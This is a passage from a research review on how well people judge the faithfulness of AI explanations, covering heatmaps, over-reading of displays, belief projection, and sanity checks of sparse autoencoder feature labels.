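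The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so none of its explanations, even the detailed ones, could be faithful. The experiment therefore compares an explanation that sounds informative with one that does not. The result is still a useful warning about questionnaires, because most people who had received no information reported that they understood.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a more complicated pattern. They asked 80 people whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. They answered for ten songs and then saw the predictions of a simulated AI, which was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus" explanation for each prediction. The researchers made each explanation by picking a line of the lyrics at random and asking ChatGPT to write as if that line had influenced the prediction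 most.

People who saw the bogus explanations followed the AI's suggestions less often and were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. The trust result is uncertain because only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The explanation group may have followed the AI less partly because of a chance difference between the groups. Before anyone saw the AI's predictions, that group had already answered more slowly and more accurately (70 against 63 per cent), so its members may have had more reason to keep their own answers.

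Some of the bogus explanations contained clues that they were false. One praised the singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI supposedly had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. A reader who remembered this could tell that the explanation was inaccurate without knowing anything else about the model. However, the clue came from a careless mistake that a better prompt would have prevented.

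*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People trusted the system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none, even though it was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which give the reason the program did one thing instead of another, produced more trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complex. If length and complexity lower trust, people may trust a simple but inaccurate explanation more than an accurate one that is harder to follow.

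These experiments measured trust, which may rise or fall for reasons other than how faithful a display seems. No participants had to sort a mix of true and sham displays of the same model, so the experiments do not provide a d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two apart. A student who trusted the bail model after reading a false explanation probably believed the explanation, but the students were not asked whether they did.

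### Does expertise help?

An expert on dogs knows which features distinguish a husky from a wolf, so they can use a faithful heatmap to judge whether a classifier relies on good evidence. This knowledge doesn't help them judge whether the heatmap is faithful, and it may make them more confident in an unfaithful one that marks those features.

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), 22 computer science students and 22 doctors saw images with heatmaps and rated the models behind them from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Each heatmap marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and was shown with a faithfulness score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers had explained the score beforehand, so the study tested whether participants took it into account, not whether they could detect unfaithful heatmaps themselves.

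The same people could be experts in one task and laypeople in another. Doctors were the experts at telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Students were the experts at telling male from female monarch butterflies, because the researchers had taught them, but not the doctors, what to look for. For a third task, telling two species of butterfly apart, the researchers taught both groups, so everyone was an expert. The table shows the change in average trust as a range for the four expert groups and as separate figures for the two lay groups.

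| Change in the display | Experts | Laypeople (butterflies; X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to relevant area, high faithfulness score | +1.25 to +1.81 | −0.10; +0.23 |
| Irrelevant to relevant area, low faithfulness score | +0.95 to +1.47 | +0.25; 0.00 |
| Low to high faithfulness score, relevant area | +0.05 to +0.82 | +0.45; +0.32 |
| Low to high faithfulness score, irrelevant area | −0.11 to +0.11 | +0.80; +0.09 |

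The second row is the most troubling because experts' trust rose by about a point when the heatmap marked the area they would have used themselves, even though its score was 0.05. A heatmap with that score conveys almost nothing about the model, so it should hardly matter which area it marks. One doctor wrote that seeing a heatmap match what they knew mattered more to them than "any F value stats". Participants had only just learned what the score meant, though, and some may not have understood or believed it.

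Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, while experts base theirs on agreement with what they know. The evidence for experts is good, because all eight comparisons of relevant with irrelevant areas were statistically significant. The evidence for laypeople is much weaker. Only one of the four effects of the faithfulness score was significant, and it came from the doctors judging butterflies. With X-rays, the students barely responded to the score. When the heatmap marked the relevant area, the doctors responded more than the students did, by 0.82 points, but this was not quite significant after correction for the number of tests.

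Technical knowledge might be more useful than knowledge of the subject, but the evidence is thin. Most participants in the dog study had experience with machine learning, and those who saw integrated gradients still rated the model that relied on backgrounds no lower than the healthy one. Everyone who used the diet app had a background in information technology, and nine of the ten who received empty explanations trusted the algorithm. Neither study compared these participants with people who lacked technical training. Technical skill should matter more when people can use it, for example by randomising the weights and redrawing a heatmap, but that requires access to the model.

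## Why do people read more into a clear display than it says?

A reader can understand everything a faithful display shows and still draw a false conclusion that the display doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues designed their experiment to study this mistake. Their participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four displays of a simple model of disease risk. A bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. A decision-surface plot showed how the model's prediction for one person would change if two of their measurements changed and the rest stayed the same. A counterfactual explanation described in one sentence the smallest change in two measurements that would reverse the prediction for a person. The last display was the full model, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with a table of weights.

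For each display, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. One statement the plot settled was that raising the person's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would move them from low to high risk. Readers could check this by finding the right spot on the plot. One statement it left open was that glucose and body mass index influenced the person's result more than any other measurement. The plot cannot show this because it omits the other measurements, and the researchers had picked these two at random from those the model used.

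The table shows how often participants were right about each kind of statement, and how strongly they agreed that the display was easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. Agreement is given in points above or below the full model on a seven-point scale. Xuan and colleagues report an average for the open statements only for the counterfactual explanation, so the other three figures in that column are rough estimates from their regression coefficients.

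| Display | Settled statements: right | Open statements: right | Easy to understand | Sufficiently detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% | about 20% | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Full model | 50% | about 27% | 0 | 0 |

Participants better understood the displays they rated as easier, but these ratings did not indicate when they were reading too much into a display. With every display except the counterfactual explanation, participants scored below the 33 per cent expected from guessing on the open statements, where the right answer was always "cannot infer".

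Xuan and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the most comprehensible displays are also the most misleading. Participants found the full model hardest and understood it least, yet they over-read it about as often as the plot and the bar chart, with no statistically significant differences among the three. They over-read only the counterfactual explanation less often. The plot is the best comparison for it, because both concern two measurements of one person and were tested with similar open statements. Participants were noticeably more likely to see that a question was left open when they read the counterfactual sentence than when they looked at the plot.

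Some of the over-reading may come from how people take tests, since those who expect every question to have an answer may be reluctant to choose "cannot infer". Participants chose it for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was right for four. By the same rough estimates, they chose it for about 28 per cent of the open statements and 19 per cent of the settled ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two.

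On settled statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong, whichever display they saw. But on open statements about the bar chart and the full model, people who over-read the display were more confident than those who saw its limits. There was no reliable difference for the plot or the counterfactual explanation. The least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, which suggests that unsure people weren't simply picking it as the safe answer.

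Participants with a technical background did better on the settled statements, averaging 2.7 out of 4 compared with 2.5 for the rest, but had no clear advantage on the open ones. People who did well on the settled statements also didn't do reliably better on the open ones. Reading a display correctly and recognizing what it leaves open seem to be partly separate skills.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

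People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They found that people rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain a device or natural phenomenon, or to apply what they knew about it. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately. For example, people can tell at once whether they know a country's capital.

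Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list several proposed sources of the illusion. People who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. They also have trouble imagining a complete explanation of a complicated system, so they cannot tell how far short they fall. They overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen, and they seldom practise giving explanations. A bar chart of seven named measurements seems well suited to producing the first mistake, since it names the measurements but leaves out how the model combines them.

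Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion on people without technical training, first with 40 participants in moderated sessions and then with 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. The spreadsheet shaded each fact about a borrower by its Shapley value, which is the fact's assigned share of the difference between that borrower's prediction and the average prediction.

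Each row explains one prediction, and participants had to work out for themselves how the AI behaved in general. They could get this wrong even when every row was correct. Suppose a model predicts a 100 per cent risk for borrowers who are either married or self-employed but not both, and zero for everyone else. If the two traits are independent and each applies to half of all borrowers, the average prediction is 50 per cent. Self-employment then gets a Shapley value of +25 points for a self-employed borrower who is single and −25 for one who is married. A reader who has seen only single borrowers would conclude that self-employment raises the predicted risk, and would be wrong about the married half of the self-employed.

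Participants' sense of understanding the AI fell when the researchers tested their understanding, as the illusion predicts. But lower ratings aren't necessarily more informative. Suppose one reader rates their understanding at 6 and answers 50 per cent of questions correctly, while another rates theirs at 5 and answers 80 per cent correctly. If a test lowers both ratings by a point, the less accurate reader still gives the higher rating.

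The illusion also doesn't fully explain the over-reading. It explains why people think they know more than they do, but not why they reach the particular false conclusions they do. Participants had to use their understanding to judge an open statement about the bar chart, yet those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right. Judging whether a statement is true may be too easy to show people what they don't understand, because they don't have to produce an explanation.

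### Projecting one's own reasoning

When a display leaves gaps, readers may fill them by assuming the model does the task the way they would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. One of the labels was always correct, and the classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the photographs.

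The 76 people who saw no explanations correctly predicted 85 per cent of the classifier's right answers but only 33 per cent of its mistakes. Someone who could recognise every object and assumed that the classifier could too would predict all of the right answers and none of the mistakes. Another 66 people saw heatmaps and example images that the researchers had chosen to be helpful. They predicted 79 per cent of the right answers and 44 per cent of the mistakes, still fewer than half. For example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The heatmap gave the weathervane more weight than the building, which could lead a viewer to suspect a mistake.

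Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. In their theory, a viewer starts by expecting the AI to choose the label that they would choose. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each label, and shift towards the label whose imagined heatmap is more similar. For the photograph of the barn, the formula can be written as:

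odds of "flagpole" after the heatmap = odds before × exp[λ × (similarity to own "flagpole" map − similarity to own "barn" map)]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how strongly people respond to differences in it. Suppose a viewer is 80 per cent sure that the AI said "barn", so the odds of "flagpole" are 1 to 4. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.7 to the map they would draw for a flagpole and 0.3 to the one they would draw for a barn. If λ is 4, the odds of "flagpole" rise by a factor of about 5, and the viewer now thinks it slightly more likely than "barn", at 55 per cent. If the heatmap had instead covered the building as they expected, they would have become more certain of "barn".

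The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which the classifier had got wrong. One group of participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which gave the expected heatmaps. Others predicted the classifier's choice, 41 without heatmaps and 46 with. The results matched all six predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Without heatmaps, people expected the correct label 73 per cent of the time. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted less accurately with the heatmap than without it.

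The formula predicted people's choices better than their initial expectations alone did, and better than two variants that used a less natural measure of similarity or a less plausible response to it. The improvements were statistically reliable but not always large. The most striking result, a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual choices, was not one of the registered tests. The correlation is also high partly because the formula starts from the answers that other people gave to the same photographs without heatmaps. Yang and colleagues excluded 103 of the 240 people who drew heatmaps because their drawings differed too much from the average, so the theory may describe an average viewer better than a particular one.

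Projection may explain why readers over-read the bar chart. They can fill in the direction of an effect, which the chart leaves out, from what they have heard about diabetes, and may not notice doing so. Xuan and colleagues did not test this, but they could have by giving the measurements meaningless names, so that readers had nothing to project.

However, projection doesn't explain why people over-read the plot more than the counterfactual explanation. Readers would have associated the measurements in both with disease to the same degree, so the difference must come from the displays.

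### Ease of reading

Participants rated the plot nearly a point easier to understand than the counterfactual explanation. Perhaps a display that is easy to understand gives readers no reason to ask what is missing. Consistent with this, Xuan and colleagues also found that people were less likely to see the limits of displays for the decision tree than for the equation-based model, although they understood what the displays did show about equally well. The researchers suggest that readers are more likely to misread explanations of a model that looks simple.

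The full model doesn't fit this account well, since people found it by far the hardest display and still read too much into it. With the tree, for instance, they tended to assume that the measurement at the top was the most important, which isn't necessarily true. Haste is not a good explanation either, because participants spent about three minutes on each display, and slightly longer on the plot than on the counterfactual explanation.

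On average, how much people read into a display matched their sense of having been told enough more closely than how easy they found it. They were least satisfied with the detail in the counterfactual explanation, whose limits they recognised most often. They were more satisfied with the detail in the plot and the bar chart, which they over-read the most. This pattern can't establish a cause, because it covers only four displays and the statements about each one differed.

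The full model leaves nothing out and the plot covers only two measurements of one person, yet participants were more likely to call the plot sufficiently detailed. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people couldn't use detail they found unintelligible. If so, a rating of completeness reflects how much readers got out of a display rather than how much of the model it covers.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of ease of reading, because the displays differed in content as well as format. Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct without changing their appearance. The opposite experiment would present the same facts about a model in a polished version and a plain one, then measure comprehension, over-reading and confidence. If the polished version raised only confidence, ease of reading would be the cause of that increase.

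### Beliefs about what a system can do

People also draw conclusions about a system's abilities from explanations of its answers. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a simple defect. The systems answered questions about pictures and justified each answer in a sentence. For half of the items, the researchers gave the system the picture in greyscale but showed it to participants in colour. They selected items that the systems got right in colour and wrong in greyscale, so that the missing colour was the likely cause of each mistake.

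In one example, a system given a greyscale photograph answered that the season was autumn because the trees were green and the grass was dry. It had no information about colour and had probably guessed that the trees were green. A participant who saw green trees on the screen could easily assume that the system had received the colour information too.

Eighty people saw only the answers, and another 80 saw the answers with explanations. Both groups rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5 for each item. The table gives the average ratings for the greyscale items, where every answer was wrong.

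| Ability | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

People who saw explanations rated the systems higher on everything, including recognition of colour, although Sieker and colleagues had expected explanations to expose the problem with colour. The higher rating for colour is the clearest error, because the systems had received only greyscale pictures. The higher ratings for shapes and materials may have been justified, since a greyscale picture still shows shapes and gives some clues to materials. Explanations may also have helped people slightly in locating the fault, because the gap between the rating for colour and the average for shapes, materials and scene grew from about 0.3 to 0.4 points.

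The illusion was also modest. All the ratings in the table are below the midpoint of the scale, so participants could tell that something was wrong. They had little chance to learn what any one system could do, because each person saw a mixture of systems, with colour and greyscale items together. But people can have the same difficulty in ordinary use, where they may have only a few answers to judge from.

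These mistakes differ from over-reading a bar chart because some of the explanations were false about the system. A reader who took "the trees are green" as evidence that the system could see green had understood the sentence correctly. Projection could explain why they believed it, since they could see the green themselves. The wording gave little sign that an explanation was false. The explanations' similarity to reference explanations for the same items was nearly the same for colour and greyscale, at 0.76 and 0.74 for one system.

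### Would taking a test correct the rating?

The three proposed causes lead to different predictions about what happens when readers have to use what they have learned. If the problem is an illusion of explanatory depth, readers who try to explain the model should lower their inflated ratings, even if nobody marks their answers, because they notice they have little to say.

If ease of reading is the cause, testing readers on what the display shows would tend to confirm their good opinion of it, since people do well on such questions when a display is easy to read. Questions about what the display leaves out would be more useful, but only if readers are told the answers. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study answered such questions without feedback, and many were confidently wrong. A second display that supplies the missing information might also help, though Xuan and colleagues did not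 test this.

Readers who project their own reasoning onto a model can answer any question about it, so answering questions should not shake their confidence. They need to see cases where the model's answer differs from theirs, and an ordinary test set may contain very few. In the 2021 experiment, people without explanations predicted 85 per cent of a classifier's correct answers and 33 per cent of its mistakes. At those rates, they would score about 50 per cent on photographs where the classifier is wrong two-thirds of the time, and would have good reason to doubt their understanding. On photographs where it is right 95 per cent of the time, they would score about 82 per cent without understanding it any better.

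Feedback did lower participants' ratings of their own understanding in Kim and colleagues' experiments. That result fits all three causes, because the participants had both answered the questions and seen their scores. But feedback is not always enough, because many of Baer and colleagues' participants practised with feedback on poor heatmaps and still said they understood the AI.

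## Do displays of neurons and features show what the model uses?

To make a feature dashboard, researchers run many texts or images through a model and record how strongly one neuron or SAE feature responds to each. They keep the items with the strongest activations, highlight the words or regions responsible, and write a label for what they have in common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *DECODE*. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is probably about mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about typos.

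An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to label. Researchers usually have one language model write the labels and a second score them, and nobody looks at most of the results. The second model scores each label by using it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

A label can fit every example on a dashboard and still describe the feature poorly. Suppose a collection contains 100 harmful requests, and a feature responds to 20 of them and to nothing else. The dashboard would show only harmful requests, so "harmful requests" would seem a perfect label, but anyone who used the feature to detect them would miss 80. The vaguer label "requests" would fit the examples equally well.

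*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes perhaps the most common test of a label, in which people look at the inputs that activate a unit most and say whether the label fits them. The labels "harmful requests" and "requests" would both score 100 per cent. A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either. "Harmful requests" then scores 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, and "requests" scores even lower. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a test for online workers that also covers all inputs, not just those that activate the unit most.

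The examples that activate a unit most strongly may also fit several labels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, imagine a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the greenery behind them. Feature visualisation is meant to solve this problem. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the unit responds very strongly, so the finished image should contain only what the unit responds to.

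### Choosing between two images

Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether these synthetic images help people predict how the units of an image classifier respond. The images helped, but no more than natural photographs that activated the same units strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues extended the test to nine image models. On each trial, people saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They chose which of two new photographs better matched the strongly activating images, without having to name what the unit detected. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and analysed the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

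With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Synthetic images helped less in all seven models for which the researchers made them. The models had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about a million to 400 million images, but units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in those trained on more images. If anything, people did slightly worse with the newest designs than with GoogLeNet, the oldest.

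The 80 per cent figure comes from the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs were also among the most and least activating in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation and a matching point at the other end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of the collection does, but people's accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. In a harder version with synthetic images as examples, accuracy was close to chance.

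A reader who knew exactly what a unit responds to would have passed the harder tests too, so people had learned mainly about extreme activations. One objection is that milder activations may have different causes from the strongest ones, which would make the harder tests unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that activations tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. That makes the objection less likely to be right but doesn't rule it out, because several overlapping causes can also produce a smooth curve. An overseer who reads a dashboard also needs to know about the milder activations, since they are far more common. The units that people predicted best in the easy test were not reliably the ones they could still predict in the harder tests, so a clean set of examples doesn't identify the units that people can predict across a wider range of activations.

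Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3. Confident answers were right more often than unsure ones for almost all the models with natural photographs, but for at most two models with synthetic images. People were also more confident with natural photographs, so a developer who compared the two formats by confidence would have picked the better one.

This is among the more encouraging results for readers' own judgement, but the conditions were favourable. Participants learned after every trial whether they were right, and the comparison covers only the easy test. It also pools many people's answers, so some of the link between confidence and accuracy may come from confident people being better at the task rather than from individuals knowing which of their answers were right.

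### Finding the odd one out

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) propose a test for language models that also needs no label. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if the person can't put the difference into words. The person sees five short texts and has to find the one that doesn't activate the feature. In the other four, the activating words are highlighted. In the odd one out, random words are highlighted, which may sometimes give it away.

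The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2. They were right 64 per cent of the time, while random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 55 per cent of the time.

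The test drew on the whole range of activations, unlike an ordinary dashboard. For each trial, Paulo and Belrose chose one tenth of the range at random and took the four activating texts from it. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent when the texts came from the top tenth. A dashboard that shows only the strongest examples would therefore make these features look easier to understand than they are, although people still did much better than chance on weaker examples.

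In a variant of the test, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the range of activation strengths. When four texts were among the strongest examples and one was weak, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, picked out the weak one in 51 per cent of trials. If weak and strong activations had the same meaning, it should have done so in about 20 per cent, by chance. For many features, then, the weak examples differ noticeably from the strong ones on which the label is based.

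People can test only a few features, so Paulo and Belrose also had several language models do the original task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the 105 features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On a subset of the features, correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 for four strong models but were only 0.52 for a weaker one. The human scores were imprecise because each feature had only 10 to 20 trials. With 15 trials, chance alone can move a score of 64 per cent by about 24 points in either direction, so the true agreement may be higher than the correlation suggests.

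On a smaller set of 40 features, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. However, both researchers study SAEs, and they designed the test. People without that background might do worse, and their scores might match a language model's less closely.

### When researchers rate the labels

The older approach is to ask people whether a label is good. In a forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne rated the automatic labels of 50 features from the language model Gemma 2 2B. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, account for weak ones and edge cases, have clear limits, mention effects on the output and fit into one or two sentences. Nineteen labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the output, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

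They then had interpretability researchers write labels that met all the criteria. The researchers used Neuronpedia, a website of feature dashboards where they could test their own prompts and strengthen a feature to see how the output changed. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the labels by using them to predict which texts activated each feature. On 27 features, its predictions were right 58 per cent of the time with the researchers' labels and 85 per cent with the automatic ones. The researchers' label had the best overall score for only one feature.

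For example, an automatic label that read "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent. An expert's label for the same feature also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were more accurate but that the qualifying details confused the judge. They say weak activations make up more than 98 per cent of the total and are much noisier than the strongest examples, so an accurate label has to be complicated.

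The experts may instead have been wrong. They had followed a list of criteria for good labels, and the researchers who wrote the list also judged that the labels met it. The labels held up in manual checks, but nobody tested them on a second group of people or with a stronger judge. Until someone does, the disagreement shows only that meeting researchers' criteria is different from scoring well with an automatic judge. The odd-one-out test avoids this dispute because it uses no labels, but it also can't show whether any particular label is true.

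### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fails to activate on texts like the ones on its dashboard. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, such as sentences about watermelons, and had it write ten more of the same kind. They then ran the new texts through the model under study. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

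Tian and colleagues tested features from an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels an automatic judge scored at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Those 82 are only 6 per cent of the total, although Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this work as finding poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. The true share may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, and those that remained may have been simpler than average. Some of the excluded features were too rare, and others stopped responding when the researchers shortened the texts.

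A feature might correctly fail to activate on new texts if they were poor imitations of its activating examples. To check this, annotators compared the new texts with those examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. They rarely confused either kind with texts written for unrelated features, which they always rated as weakly related or unrelated.

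This check is also close to a test of people who read dashboards. If readers had predicted that the feature would respond to every text they found indistinguishable from the examples, they would have accepted real and failed texts almost equally often. The difference corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15. With only 24 real and 62 failed texts, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so readers may be somewhat able to tell them apart. The failed texts also came from a program designed to imitate the examples, and ordinary texts that the feature doesn't respond to might be easier to spot.

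Feature absorption is one cause of these gaps. An SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so when a text is about algebra, a specific "algebra" feature may activate while the general "mathematics" feature does not. A reader who sees only the "mathematics" dashboard has no reason to expect this exception. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe a worse case, in which two features divide up mathematical terms with no discernible rule. Each dashboard looks clear on its own, so readers can see the problem only by comparing them. Making SAEs larger may not help, since Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew.

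### Active is not the same as used

A reader who could predict a feature's every activation might still not know what it does. A feature may be active whenever a text mentions a bridge, but later layers of the model may not use it. Conversely, a test that measures only how well a label predicts which texts activate a feature gives no credit for describing the feature's effect correctly. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they examined are better explained by the model's next word than by the preceding text. An expert concluded that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications. On this kind of activation test, that label scored 55 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent for an automatic label that described the preceding text.

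A dashboard can include evidence of a feature's effects, such as a list of the words it makes more likely. Stronger evidence comes from changing the feature and watching the output, as in the experiment that swapped Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features for California ones. Without such evidence, a dashboard supports claims only about when a feature is active, and readers who take it to show what the model relies on are making an assumption.

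### Features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the randomisation test for heatmaps to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. If label scores measured how well an SAE reveals what a model has learned, the scores should be much lower for the copies.

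A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control condition, where the researchers replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared.

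The control suggests why the random copies did so well. A random network still receives the same numbers each time it reads "bridge" and passes some trace of them along, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word. The feature's dashboard would highlight "bridge" in every excerpt, and the label "the word 'bridge'" would be correct. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned anything about bridges. Heap and colleagues think that random networks may preserve structure already present in language or add some of their own, and they leave open which matters more.

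They did find a difference that the label scores had not shown when they measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words. In the trained models, this spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features there represent ideas that many words can express. In the random copies, most features stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer.

Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores did separate a trained model from a random one. That model had a single layer, and Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. These results don't contradict the main finding, which concerns what an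 average label score can establish rather than whether SAEs find anything real.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds a direction for each feature and uses those of the active features to rebuild the original activation. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In the third, called soft-frozen, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

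A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote labels for the features and used them to judge whether texts activated those features. The average label score was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, where guessing would give 0.50. On a test of causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. That test changes a few features of a word such as "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the SAE found the model's own features, even when the test involves an intervention.

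The baselines were less random than this comparison suggests. The best match came from the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88 on labels with one type of SAE. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allows a direction to be the sum of 0.8 parts random direction and 0.6 parts learned direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Its encoder was also trained. The versions with a fully frozen part did worse on several measures. With one type of SAE, for instance, they accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 85 per cent for the fully trained version. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of features had label scores above 0.7.

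We can't tell from the label scores whether training adds little or whether the soft-frozen SAEs scored well because they had learned a good deal. This supports the narrower conclusion that Korznikov and colleagues draw. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest that any new type of SAE should clearly beat the baselines.

They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features; one recovered only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as is usual in real models, the first three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them common features. Real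 activations may have a different structure, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering the features that produced them.

### What automatic scores imply for people

The judges in both control experiments were language models, so neither directly shows that people would be fooled. The evidence from the odd-one-out test makes it likely that people would at least find many of the random networks' features easy to understand. Paulo and Belrose also calculated both kinds of label score used in the control experiments for their 105 features. Scores based on highlighted words, which Heap and colleagues used, had a correlation of 0.77 with human performance. Scores based on whole texts, which Korznikov and colleagues used, had a correlation of only 0.48, so their result is a weaker guide to what people would find. All 105 features came from a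 trained model, and the correlations could be different for features of random networks.

People may also notice patterns that an automatic judge's score does not reflect. The judge only has to predict activations, which is easy for a feature that responds to a single word. But a person who browsed 50 dashboards from a late layer of a random network might well become suspicious if nearly all of them were about single words. The soft-frozen SAEs would be harder to detect this way. Korznikov and colleagues looked through the best-scoring features from their baselines and found abstract ones, such as a feature for words that express kindness and other good qualities. This was not a blind test, because they knew where the features came from and picked the best.

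Several teams have studied people using SAE features, but mostly with other aims. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a study of how much each part of an interface helped 12 computer science students understand and explore features, and how usable the whole interface was. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two hours learning and using a table of features for a text classifier. The researchers first set practice questions to check that participants could read the table correctly, then let them explore freely. Free exploration can show how people work with a tool, but it doesn't produce a score for what they learned about the model.

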